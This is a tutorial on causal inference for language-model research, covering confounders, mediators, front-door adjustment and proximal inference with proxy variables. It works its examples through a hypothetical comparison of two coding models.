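# Causal inference with language models: mediators, proxy variables and the limits of observational adjustment

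## Confounders, mediators and proxies: the concepts needed

Causal inference is the study of what would happen if something took a different value, and of what one must assume to learn the answer from data. Its methods developed in statistics, epidemiology and economics, typically to study the effects of things like a drug or a job-training scheme. Researchers now apply them to language models, which are neural networks that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. They ask whether a component inside the network produces a particular behaviour, whether a batch of training documents gave the model an ability, and whether one assistant does better work than another or just gets easier work.

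Every such question has a *treatment* X, the variable one imagines changing, and an *outcome* Y, the variable that might respond. Each unit (a patient, a task, a prompt) has two *potential outcomes*, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. Only one of them occurs, so the effect on an individual generally can't be determined. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe this as a missing-data problem. Most studies instead estimate the average effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the mean over a population. The exact quantity a study aims to estimate is its *estimand*.

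In a *causal graph*, each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, with no loops. The *do-operator*, written do(X = x), represents an outside intervention that sets X to x regardless of what would normally have determined it. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) defines the matching operation on the graph as deleting only the arrows that enter X. So P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X happened to be x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y when someone sets X to x. A randomised trial removes the arrows into treatment in practice, because random assignment replaces the usual reasons for getting it.

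### Confounding, with numbers

A *confounder* Z affects both the treatment X and the outcome Y. The causal graph has the arrows Z → X and Z → Y, plus X → Y if the treatment affects the outcome. The route X ← Z → Y is a *back-door path* because it connects X to Y and starts with an arrow into X. It carries association that is not part of the treatment's effect.

A hypothetical company routes programming tasks to two models, A and B. It sends most easy tasks to A and most hard ones to B.

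| Difficulty | Share of all tasks | Portion sent to A | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Hard | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

B is better than A on both easy and hard tasks, yet the company's log shows A succeeding 82% of the time (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50) and B 67% of the time (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60). The log is accurate, but the raw rates weight each model's results by the mix of tasks that model received. *Back-door adjustment* compares the models within each level of difficulty and then averages across levels, weighting both models' results by each level's share of all tasks. That gives A 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70 and B 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775, so the ranking reverses.

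The adjustment is a short derivation, and each step costs an assumption:

```
E[Y(x)] = Σz E[Y(x) | Z = z] P(Z = z)
        = Σz E[Y(x) | X = x, Z = z] P(Z = z)
        = Σz E[Y | X = x, Z = z] P(Z = z)
```

The first line is ordinary averaging. The second needs *no unmeasured confounding*, which means that among tasks of equal difficulty, the choice of model must be unrelated to how well the task would have gone under either model. If the router also sent angry customers to B, and angry customers reject good work, the second line does not hold. The third line needs *consistency*, which means that the recorded outcome of a task sent to model x is Y(x), so "model A" must refer to a single treatment. If the vendor swapped in a new version halfway through the log, the estimate is an average over two treatments.

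*Overlap* (also called positivity) requires that every kind of task had some chance of going to either model. Without it, some terms on the last line would have no data behind them. If the router had sent all hard tasks to B, the log would contain no data for estimating A's 0.50, and further logging would not help. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, distinguish this structural failure from the milder one where a combination is possible but happens to be missing from the sample. They also list a fourth condition, non-interference, which requires that one unit's treatment not affect another's outcome.

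An effect is *identified* if the assumptions, combined with unlimited data of the kind available, would determine a single value for it. Statisticians usually cannot test these assumptions with the same data, so they must argue for them from knowledge of how the data arose.

### Proxies

Suppose now that the log does not record difficulty, only whether the customer's message was short or long. Message length is a *proxy variable* because it carries imperfect information about difficulty, the confounder. In the graph, its only arrow comes from the confounder (Z → W). Say that 80% of easy tasks come with short messages and 80% of hard tasks with long ones. Adjusting for length then puts A at about 0.79 and B at about 0.70. A's lead shrinks from 15 points to 9, but the ranking is still wrong, and an analyst who believed this adjustment had controlled for difficulty would be more confident in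 it than before.

A proxy's position in the causal graph matters more than how well it measures the confounder. If the router had chosen the model using only message length, the back-door path would run model ← length ← difficulty → success, and adjusting for length would remove the confounding completely, however poorly length tracks difficulty. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) gives this as a case where the right variable to adjust for is not a common cause of treatment and outcome. When the only proxy is a noisy measurement that lies off the back-door path, other methods are needed. Front-door adjustment, which uses a mediator, and proximal inference, which uses two suitable proxies, can sometimes recover the effect under further assumptions.

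### Variables that adjustment should leave alone

It is tempting to adjust for everything in the log. This is a mistake, and a common one.

A *mediator* M lies on the causal path from treatment to outcome, X → M → Y, often alongside a direct arrow X → Y. If B succeeds more often because it runs its code before answering, then comparing A and B only on tasks where both ran their code removes the advantage the comparison was meant to measure. Cinelli and colleagues point out that adjusting for a consequence of the mediator also removes part of the effect that passes through M. If a hidden variable U affects both M and Y, holding M fixed also opens the path X → M ← U → Y and adds an association between X and Y that was absent before.

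That happens because M is a *collider* on this path, meaning that two arrows point into it. A collider blocks the path unless we condition on it, which makes its causes associated. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, illustrate this with a simplified picture of British testing early in the pandemic, when tests went to front-line health workers and to people ill enough for hospital. The graph is occupation → tested ← severity. Among the people tested, health workers appear to get mild disease because everyone else in the sample is very sick. Restricting the sample to tested people conditions on the collider, even if the analysis adjusts for nothing. Griffith and colleagues note that such selection can create, shrink or reverse an association.

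Adjusting for a variable measured before the treatment can also introduce bias. Cinelli and colleagues draw the graph X ← U1 → Z ← U2 → Y, in which Z precedes the treatment and correlates with both treatment and outcome. Older textbook advice would be to adjust for Z, but doing so biases an estimate that was unbiased without the adjustment.

### Direct and indirect effects

Sometimes the mediator is the point of interest, and the question becomes how much of an effect passes through it. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease. Write M(1) for the aspirin a patient would take if given the drug and M(0) for the amount without it. Then Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome when the patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken untreated. With such nested quantities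 one can define:

| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] |
| Natural direct effect (NDE) | E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))] |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] |

The NDE and the NIE add up to the total effect because the middle term cancels. The NIE and the PIE both measure the effect of the same change to the mediator, with the treatment on for the NIE and off for the PIE. In a linear system, this effect doesn't depend on whether the treatment is on, so the two are equal.

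Authors disagree about the names. Under Pearl's 2001 definition, the natural indirect effect (NIE) is the effect of withholding the drug but giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. This is the PIE in the table. Igelström and colleagues use the table's names, as do Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, because the experiment most often run on language-model components measures the version with the treatment on. From here on, NIE always means the version with the treatment on.

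*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example of a drug that first activates a protein in the body and then attacks the disease jointly with it. Neither the drug nor the active protein works without the other. If a cure is scored as 1, the total effect is 1, the NDE is 0, the NIE is 1 and the PIE is 0. Two researchers studying the same patients could both report "the natural indirect effect" and correctly give different answers, one giving the NIE of 1 and the other the PIE of 0. The difference between their answers is the interaction effect (INT), which measures how far the mediator's effect depends on the state of everything else.

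No ordinary trial can measure Y(1, M(0)) directly in people. Pearl, following Robins and Greenland, observes that this would require testing the same patients both with and without the drug. Estimates from human data therefore rely on an additional assumption about how what happens in one hypothetical world relates to what happens in another.

### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: what seeing X tells us about Y (*association*), what happens to Y if we set X (*intervention*), and what would have happened in a particular case, given what actually did (*counterfactual*). In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) build a small medical model in which the levels give very different answers. Some patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Doctors tend to prescribe a drug for a symptom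 that only resistant patients show, and the drug helps those patients but harms everyone else.

At the level of association, 74% of those who took the drug survive, against 32% of those who did not. At the level of intervention, 25% would survive if everybody took it and 40% if nobody did. At the counterfactual level, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. Even a perfect trial provides data only up to the level of intervention. Wang and colleagues give the example of a bettor who calls heads, loses, and misses a $10,000 prize. Calling heads rather than tails has no effect on average, but it cost this bettor $10,000 on this toss.

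Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the levels to a model that refuses harmful requests. The three questions are whether some internal signal predicts refusal, whether overwriting the signal changes how often the model refuses, and which change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt it complied with. They annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and judged that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. Since they graded the claims by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", the figure is evidence of loose wording more than of false findings.

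### What is inside a language model, and what is outside it

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or fragments of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which move information between token positions, and a block called an MLP, which works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to a running total at each position, the *residual stream*, which later layers take as input. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The intermediate numbers it computes for a given input are called *activations*. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before the answer, and those tokens become part of the input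 for every later token.

In mediation terms, a language model's prompt is the treatment, its output is the outcome, and an attention head's activation is a mediator. That activation is never the only path from prompt to output, because the residual stream carries information past every component.

Once a model's weights are frozen, an experimenter can read and set every variable in this graph. Pearl could not both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated, but an experimenter can run the same prompt under both conditions, with any random draws held fixed. Estimating Y(1, M(0)) takes one more run with an activation overwritten. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that anyone who knows the mechanisms themselves can compute any causal quantity. However, Joshi and colleagues stress that these mechanisms concern activations, while people want to make claims about concepts such as honesty,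 and activations do not come labeled with those concepts.

Researchers can experiment far less on how a model is trained, how people use it and how authors write than on the frozen model itself. Retraining a large model to test the effect of leaving out each document is too expensive. Usage logs rarely record why users chose a model, and polite authors differ from rude ones in many ways besides politeness. In all three cases the confounders are often hidden, so analysts have to rely on proxies and on assumptions that they cannot check with their data.

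## What can be identified when a confounder is hidden

Suppose the company from the routing example never recorded how difficult its tasks were. Difficulty is then a hidden confounder, and from the log we can compute only the raw success rates, 82% for A and 67% for B, each on half of the tasks. Papers on this problem usually write U for the hidden confounder and Z for one of its proxies, so difficulty is U from here on.

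### Two causal models that fit the same log

The true explanation of the log is that B is better by 7.5 points and the router gave it most of the hard tasks. Another possible explanation is that the router assigned tasks at random, difficulty made no difference to success, and A is better by 15 points. Both explanations predict the same log, however long the company keeps logging, so no statistical method can tell them apart from the log alone. The effect is therefore not identified. Schott (2026), in *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions*, makes the same point about flu vaccination and hospital stays for respiratory infections. There the hidden confounder is health awareness, which affects both whether people get vaccinated and how often they are hospitalized.

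Recording many treatments that share a hidden cause, and inferring that cause from their pattern, does not necessarily identify the treatments' effects. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019) gives counterexamples and suggests adding proxy variables as one alternative.

To get any further, the analyst has to make an assumption that rules out one of the two explanations. It can be about a mediator that the confounder doesn't directly affect, or about proxies that the confounder affects.

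### The front-door route

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, showed how to use causal diagrams to determine whether a set of assumptions identifies an effect. The paper also introduced the front-door criterion, which uses a mediator to identify an effect despite a hidden confounder.

Take two other models, C and D, which are identical except that D is more likely to run its code before answering. D does so on 80% of tasks and C on 20%, whatever the difficulty. The router sends 80% of easy tasks to C and 80% of hard ones to D, and half of all tasks are easy. Success depends on difficulty and on whether the code was run:

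| | Easy | Hard | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code run | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Code not run | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

If C handled every task, it would succeed on 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 68% of them. D would succeed on 77%. The success rates in the log put the two in the wrong order, with C at 79.4% and D at 67.4%.

Guo, Wen and Shpitser (2026), in *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding*, state the conditions under which a mediator M solves the problem:

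- M carries the whole effect, so every causal path from treatment to outcome passes through it.
- No back-door path between treatment and mediator is open. In particular, the two have no hidden common cause.
- The treatment blocks every back-door path from mediator to outcome.

Running the code meets all the conditions here. The only back-door path from running the code to success is code run ← model ← difficulty → success, and holding the model fixed blocks it.

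The formula comes from estimating the two links of the chain separately and then joining them. The link from treatment to mediator is unconfounded, so the observed frequencies give it directly. The link from mediator to outcome needs back-door adjustment, with the treatment as the variable to adjust for:

```
P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x)
P(y | do(m)) = Σx' P(y | x', m) P(x')

P(y | do(x)) = Σm P(m | x) Σx' P(y | x', m) P(x')
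```

The last line combines the treatment's effect on M with M's effect on the outcome. This is valid because the treatment affects the outcome only by changing M. Here x' ranges over both models, regardless of which model x the calculation is for.

In the log, when the code was run, C succeeded on 89% of tasks and D on 71%. When it was not run, the rates were 77% and 53%. Each model got half the tasks, so the inner sum weights each pair equally and gives 0.80 and 0.65, the right-hand column of the table. Weighting these by how often each model runs its code gives 0.68 for C and 0.77 for D. Both estimates are correct, even though the calculation did not use difficulty.

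The error depends on which condition is violated. For example, suppose D also writes better code, which adds 5 points on every task and brings its true lead to 14 points. The formula still returns 9 because it captures only the part of the effect that goes through running the code.

Suppose instead that some repositories don't allow code to run, and the router sends those to C. C's rate of 20% then partly reflects the repositories, and P(m | x) no longer measures how often C would run its code if it got every task.

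Or suppose some customers attach good test files, which make either model more likely to run its code and also more likely to succeed for other reasons. Tasks where the model ran its code would then succeed more often even if running it were useless. Adjusting for which model did the task doesn't help, because the test files affect success under both models.

The formula also needs overlap. If D always ran its code and C never did, the log would contain no case of D answering without running its code. A front-door mediator must carry the whole effect of the treatment, but it must also vary because of causes other than the treatment. Those causes must be unrelated to the outcome except through the mediator.

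Guo, Wen and Shpitser report the common criticism that mediators rarely meet the front-door conditions in the problems where people worry about hidden confounding. A hidden cause of treatment and outcome often affects the mediator too. For example, real models may well run their code more often on hard tasks. "Front-door prompting", which uses a language model's written reasoning as the mediator, depends on the same conditions.

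### Two proxies and a bridge

Proximal causal inference uses two proxies of the hidden confounder instead of a mediator. In Schott's vaccination example, one proxy is the number of cancer screenings a person has had and the other is traumatic injuries. Health awareness should affect both. But a flu vaccine does not prevent broken bones, so if vaccinated people have fewer injuries, something other than the vaccine must account for it. The association between vaccination and injuries therefore indicates how strong the confounding is. Epidemiologists call such proxies negative controls.

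The company has two candidates. W is message length, short or long, as before. Z is a tag, "quick fix" or "big job", that customers pick from a menu. Each points to the right difficulty 80% of the time. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, proved that two such proxies can identify the effect, provided that:

- difficulty accounts for all the confounding, so that adjusting for it would work if the log contained it;
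- among tasks of equal difficulty, message length is unrelated to the tag and to the choice of model, written W ⊥ (Z, X) | U;
- among tasks of equal difficulty that went to the same model, the tag is unrelated to success, written Z ⊥ Y | (U, X);
- the proxies carry enough information about difficulty, in a sense made exact below.

Overlap must also hold within each level of the hidden difficulty. The two proxies cannot be swapped. The router may use the tag but must not use message length. A longer message may help the model succeed, but the tag must not be given to the models.

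When all the variables are discrete, the proof takes a few lines of matrix algebra. Let P(W | U) be the matrix whose columns give the distribution of message length at each level of difficulty, and let P(y | U, x) be the row of success rates of model x at each level. The independence conditions give two factorisations:

```
P(W | Z, x) = P(W | U) P(U | Z, x)
P(y | Z, x) = P(y | U, x) P(U | Z, x)
```

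Everything on the left is in the log, and everything on the right involves the hidden U. Assume that W, Z and U have the same number of levels and that P(W | Z, x) is invertible, which forces both matrices on the right of the first line to be invertible too. Solving that line for P(U | Z, x) and putting the result into the second gives

```
P(y | Z, x) = P(y | U, x) P(W | U)⁻¹ P(W | Z, x)
```

Now multiply on the right by P(W | Z, x)⁻¹ and then by the column P(W), which equals P(W | U) P(U):

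```
P(y | Z, x) P(W | Z, x)⁻¹ P(W) = P(y | U, x) P(W | U)⁻¹ P(W | U) P(U)
                               = P(y | U, x) P(U)
                               = P(y | do(x))
```

The matrix P(W | U), which describes how accurate message length is as a proxy, cancels out. The analyst doesn't need to know that this accuracy is 80%, and in general could not work it out under these conditions. Earlier matrix corrections for a badly measured confounder required the analyst to get that figure from outside the study.

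The row P(y | Z, x) P(W | Z, x)⁻¹ is the *bridge function*. It assigns a number h(w, x) to each message length w and model x, and one can also define it as the solution of the *bridge equation*

```
P(y | z, x) = Σw h(w, x) P(w | z, x)    for every z
```

Averaging h(w, x) over how common each message length is among all tasks then gives the effect of setting the model to x.

### The task example, solved

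With difficulty missing, the company's log contains the following:

| Model | Tag | Share of short messages | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Quick fix | 0.765 | 0.876 |
| A | Big job | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| B | Quick fix | 0.500 | 0.775 |
| B | Big job | 0.235 | 0.621 |

Adjusting for message length alone left A ahead of B, 0.788 to 0.698. Adjusting for the tag as well gives 0.764 and 0.719, which is closer but still in the wrong order. A third proxy of the same kind would narrow the gap further, but no finite number of these noisy proxies would measure difficulty exactly.

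The bridge equation uses the same log differently. For model A it is a pair of equations, one for each tag:

```
0.765 h(short) + 0.235 h(long) = 0.876
0.500 h(short) + 0.500 h(long) = 0.700
```

Solving with the unrounded figures gives h(short) = 1.033 and h(long) = 0.367. The same steps for B give 1.067 and 0.483. Half of all messages are short, so A's values average to 0.70 and B's to 0.775. These are the true success rates, and B's is higher.

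The bridge value for short messages can exceed 1 because it is not a success rate. The bridge values are chosen so that their weighted average at each level of difficulty equals A's success rate at that level. Easy tasks come with short messages 80% of the time, and 0.8 × 1.033 + 0.2 × 0.367 = 0.90, which is A's success rate on easy tasks. For hard tasks the weights swap and the average is 0.50. Because message length is an imperfect indicator of difficulty, each average mixes both bridge values, so the averages are closer together than the values themselves. The bridge values must therefore be further apart than 0.90 and 0.50, which here puts one of them above 1.

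The less accurate the proxy, the further apart the bridge values must be. If message length were accurate only 60% of the time, A's bridge values would be 1.7 and −0.3. This wide gap would not matter with unlimited data.

### Completeness

*Completeness* makes "enough information" precise. It requires that, for each treatment x, the only function g with E[g(U) | z, x] = 0 for every value of z is the function that is zero everywhere. In other words, Z carries some information about every feature of the confounder U. When U and Z are discrete, this is a condition on the rank of a matrix, and Z needs at least as many levels as U. For example, if U is task difficulty, with levels easy, medium and hard, a tag with two values cannot satisfy completeness, because two equations do not determine three unknowns.

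For continuous variables, the sum in the bridge equation becomes an integral, giving a Fredholm equation of the first kind. If completeness in U holds, any solution gives the right effect, even if there are several, but this condition does not guarantee that a solution exists. Miao and colleagues guarantee one by also assuming some regularity conditions and another completeness condition, which links Z to W.

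The requirement on levels need not hold for every hidden confounder, which matters because real confounders can take any number of values. *On Proximal Causal Learning with Many Hidden Confounders* (Vlassis, Hebda and colleagues, 2020) shows that further hidden confounders can have arbitrarily many levels, provided that a simpler confounder U sits at a bottleneck between them, and that the proxies have as many levels as U. In the paper's simulations of four such graphs, ordinary regression misjudged the effect by 7% to 24%, while the proximal formula was off by about 0.2% or less. The simulations satisfied the assumptions by design, so they confirm the algebra but provide little evidence of how often real systems have such bottlenecks.

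When Z has too few levels to identify the effect, the data can sometimes still show that an effect exists. If the choice of model made no difference at any level of difficulty, success rates would differ across models and tags only because the mix of difficulties differed, and those differences in mix would also show up in message length. Miao and colleagues turn this into a statistical test, which requires W to have as many levels as U, and more combinations of treatment and Z than U has levels. A rejection is evidence that the treatment has an effect, but it doesn't measure the effect's size.

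### Recovering the hidden variable itself

Before the bridge function was introduced, Kuroki and Pearl (2014), in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, derived conditions under which the causal effect can be recovered from proxies of an unmeasured confounder, with or without an external study of the proxies' accuracy. Their method reconstructs the distribution of the hidden variable and then applies ordinary back-door adjustment. Guo, Ogburn and Shpitser (2025), in *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification*, call this *array decomposition*.

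The central step is an eigendecomposition. If message length, tag and success are mutually independent given difficulty and model, the log determines both matrices on the left of

```
P(y, W | Z, x) P(W | Z, x)⁻¹ = P(W | U) diag(P(y | U, x)) P(W | U)⁻¹
```

The eigenvalues of the product are the success rates at each level of difficulty, and its eigenvectors give the accuracy of message length as a measure of difficulty. The eigenvalues are 0.90 and 0.50 for model A, and 0.95 and 0.60 for model B. The analyst cannot tell from the decomposition which level is "easy", but does not need to, because the adjustment formula averages over the levels. The eigenvectors are the same for both models, so the analyst can match A's 0.90 with B's 0.95.

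| | Bridge equation | Array decomposition (Kuroki and Pearl) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers | The effect of the treatment | The whole distribution, hidden variable included, up to the names of its levels |
| May message length affect success directly? | Yes | No |
| Information in the proxies | Completeness, and a solution to the bridge equation | Both proxy matrices invertible |
| Extra condition | None | Some outcome has a different probability at every level of U |

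Guo, Ogburn and Shpitser show that, in the discrete case and under the independence conditions the two approaches share, every model that satisfies Kuroki and Pearl's assumptions also satisfies those of the bridge approach. There is therefore little reason to make Kuroki and Pearl's stronger assumptions if only the average effect is of interest. Estimating how B does on hard tasks does require them, or something like them, because the bridge function does not generally determine B's performance on those tasks.

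The bridge approach and a more general form of array decomposition, based on a 1977 theorem by Joseph Kruskal, each cover cases the other does not. The decomposition treats W, Z and Y symmetrically, so it can work even when one of the proxies has fewer levels than the hidden variable, provided the other two variables compensate. *Proximal Causal Inference for Hidden Outcomes* (Guo, Ghassami and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea when the outcome itself is hidden. This requires three proxies for the outcome and some way to label its levels, since mixing up "success" and "failure" would reverse the sign of the effect.

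### When the mediator is the problem

The front-door formula requires the log to record whether each model ran its code. The log might record only the response time and the amount of computing used, which are proxies for running the code. Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (*Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators*, 2021) extend bridge functions to this case, both for the front-door formula and for splitting an effect into natural direct and indirect parts. They argue that mediators are almost always measured with error, so proxies are the best anyone can hope for. Guo, Ogburn and Shpitser extend the array decomposition to hidden mediators by reusing Kuroki and Pearl's proof with the mediator M in place of the confounder U.

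Front-door adjustment can fail even with an observed mediator if the hidden confounder also affects that mediator. Guo, Wen and Shpitser allow for two kinds of hidden cause. Some affect only treatment and outcome, as in the ordinary front-door graph, and need no proxies. Others also affect the mediator M, and these require proxies W and Z. If the hidden causes that affect M were observed, applying a version of the front-door formula within their levels would identify the effect. Because they are hidden, the method uses the proxies instead. The paper proves identification under three alternative sets of assumptions and tests the estimators on simulated data.

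In the C and D example, difficulty may therefore influence how often a model runs its code, provided that message length and tag are good proxies for difficulty. Customers' anger, which the proxies miss, may still confound model and success, as long as it doesn't change whether the code gets run. This relaxes the front-door conditions, but the whole effect must still pass through M, and the proxy conditions must also hold.

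### What the data cannot check

The independence conditions all involve U, so nobody can test them directly. They can fail in ordinary ways. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) points out that a treatment proxy can be invalid because it affects either the outcome or the outcome proxy. The tag would affect the outcome if the models could read it, and it would affect the outcome proxy if choosing "big job" opened a form that asked for a longer description.

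The proxies could also share a cause other than difficulty. For example, a customer in a hurry may write a short message and click "quick fix", whatever the task. Suppose each proxy is still right 80% of the time, but both are right on 70% of tasks, rather than the 64% expected if their errors were independent. The bridge equation then gives 0.761 for A and 0.721 for B, which is again the wrong order and almost the same as the estimates from ordinary adjustment for both proxies. The error can't be detected from the log, and the tag now predicts message length better than before, which could be mistaken for a good sign. The same problem can arise when a language model extracts both proxies from a single clinical note.

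Vlassis and colleagues simulated another failure, in which W influences the treatment directly. The bias of the proximal estimate grew steeply as this link strengthened, while the bias of ordinary regression stayed about the same. A bad proxy can therefore make the proximal estimate worse than ordinary regression. Very strong links made the matrix P(W | Z, x) nearly impossible to invert, which an analyst would notice, but moderate links did not.

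Papers seem to disagree about whether data can test completeness. Miao and colleagues correctly say that anyone can check whether P(W | Z, x) is invertible, but that check is enough only if U has no more levels than the proxies. A 2 × 2 matrix can be invertible when difficulty has three levels, and the formula will then return a number that need not be the effect. For continuous variables, completeness is not verifiable in general, as Guo, Ogburn and Shpitser note. They add that if Z has a higher dimension than U, distributions that satisfy completeness come arbitrarily close to any distribution that violates it. This makes exact failures less worrying, but near-failures satisfy the condition and still ruin the estimate.

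Meng, Chung and colleagues (2025) show in *Coupling Generative Modeling and an Autoencoder with the Causal Bridge* that, for a suitable bridge function, the average mismatch between the two sides of the bridge equation is at most a multiple of √(2 I(U; Z | W, x)). Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much information Z adds about U once W and the treatment are known. If W determines the confounder almost completely, Z adds little and the bound is close to zero. The practical advice is to look for an outcome proxy with little noise, though such a proxy would also make ordinary adjustment nearly correct.

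### Weak proxies and unstable estimates

The other difficulty is numerical and remains even if all the assumptions hold. With two tags, solving the bridge equation means dividing by the difference in the share of short messages between "quick fix" and "big job" tasks. Among A's tasks, that difference is 26.5 percentage points when both proxies are right 80% of the time, but 2.6 points when both are right 60% of the time. With 1,000 of A's tasks under each tag, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so in the second case the company would be dividing by a number it can barely distinguish from zero. Vlassis and colleagues suggest checking the condition number of P(W | Z, x), which measures how much inversion magnifies small errors, and use 30 as a somewhat arbitrary upper limit.

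Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies*, measure proxy strength by κ, the smallest singular value of a matrix that relates functions of Z to functions of W within each treatment group. When κ is close to zero, very different bridge functions fit the data almost equally well. Their method estimates an outcome bridge and a *treatment bridge*, its counterpart for treatment weights, so that the bias depends on the product of the errors in the two estimates. Multiplying separate bounds on these errors gives a bound in which the sampling error grows as 1/κ². They prove a tighter bound, in which the sampling error grows only as 1/κ, and show that it cannot generally be improved for these estimators.

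They also use ridge regularisation, a standard method that penalises large coefficients. In a simulation with 3,200 observations and the weakest proxies they tried, this cut the median bias by about 96%. The paper multiplies its bias figures by the square root of the sample size. Without that scaling, the bias falls from about 4.4 to about 0.19. The quantity being estimated is a probability, so the original estimate was meaningless, and the new one may still be off by about 19 percentage points, which is larger than most effects worth studying.

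The results for uncertainty are better. In 12 simulated settings, bands with a nominal coverage of 95% contained the true effects across the outcome distribution at least 99.8% of the time, and were on average about 20% wider than ideal bands. A more common method achieved coverage of 68% to 89%. The theory applies only when κ shrinks more slowly than sampling error as the data grow. The paper leaves to future work the case where the two are similar in size, as they are for the company with the 60% proxies.

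Muller, Kharel and colleagues (2026), in *PROXIMALFM*, avoid solving the equation for each new dataset. They trained a transformer on simulated datasets with known true effects, built to meet the proximal conditions. ProximalFM takes a whole table of data and, without any tuning, returns a probability distribution for the average effect among people (or tasks) with given measured characteristics. The simulated training data replace the ridge penalty used elsewhere, by making some answers more plausible than others before any real data come in.

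ProximalFM was competitive in all eight settings when tested on 288 cases that combined real measurements with simulated treatments and outcomes. Its advantage was clearest with larger datasets, strong hidden confounding and uninformative proxies. But in the nonlinear version of that setting, it stopped improving beyond about 2,000 rows, roughly the largest dataset size used in its training, and its performance remained close to that of a method that reports the same effect for everyone. A conventional proximal method kept improving with more data and overtook it.

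Its stated uncertainty was also unreliable. On data like its training data, its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. On the semi-synthetic tests they were too narrow, and the problem got worse as the datasets grew, so someone with a large log could not rely on them.

The bias from imperfect adjustment sometimes causes less error than the variance of the correct formula. On a physical test rig with known causal structure, methods that ignore the proximal conditions beat every proximal method, including ProximalFM. Muller and colleagues caution that this test covered only twelve configurations of one simple system and measured performance on an average effect, which ProximalFM was not designed to estimate. Flexible methods that just adjust for the proxies also did surprisingly well in the semi-synthetic tests, except when confounding was strong and the proxies were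 weak.

### Sensitivity analysis and bounds

With many candidate proxies, an analyst can assume that only some of them are valid. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* identifies the effect when at least a stated number of the treatment proxies are valid, even if the analyst doesn't know which. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (2025) tries to select the valid ones from the data, though so far only for linear models. Both replace an assumption about particular proxies with a weaker one about the collection, which the data also cannot confirm.

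*Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) compares proximal inference with ordinary adjustment and with instrumental variables (variables that shift the treatment and have no other connection to the outcome). It calls proximal identification "no panacea" and recommends examining how sensitive the estimate is to violations of the strategy's assumptions, whichever strategy one uses.

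*Sensitivity analysis* calculates how large a violation of an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. In the company's raw comparison, A leads B by 15 points. Let γ be the success rate on easy tasks minus the rate on hard ones, assumed to be the same for both models, and let δ be the share of easy tasks in A's workload minus the share in B's. Confounding adds γ × δ to A's apparent lead, so hidden difficulty explains all of the lead once γ × δ reaches 0.15, for example when γ is 0.3 and δ is 0.5. The company may have no records of either quantity, but its engineers can probably say whether such values are plausible. In fact, γ averages 0.375 over the two models and δ is 0.6, so confounding adds 22.5 points and turns a 7.5-point deficit into a 15-point lead.

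The same exercise works for the proxies. In the example of the hurried customers above, raising the rate at which both proxies are right from 64% to 70% was enough to reverse the ranking. An analyst who reported 0.70 and 0.775 from the bridge equation should report that reversal too.

One can also report *bounds*, the range of effects compatible with the data and any remaining assumptions, instead of a single number. With no assumptions about confounding, A's success rate on the tasks it never received could be anything from 0 to 1, so its overall rate lies between 0.41 and 0.91. B's lies between 0.335 and 0.835 for the same reason. A's advantage is therefore between −42.5 and +57.5 percentage points. For a yes-or-no outcome and two treatments, this range is always 100 points wide, so it never rules out zero.

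The range narrows if the company can safely make a modest assumption, that the tasks it sent to B were on average no easier, for either model, than those it sent to A. A's overall success rate is then at most 0.82 and B's is at least 0.67, so A's advantage lies between −42.5 points and the +15 points in the raw log. Proxies can also provide bounds when they do not determine a single value. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (2023) derives such bounds for several cases, including a front-door model in which the mediator is hidden but the analyst has a proxy for it.

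## Measuring mediation inside a model by activation patching

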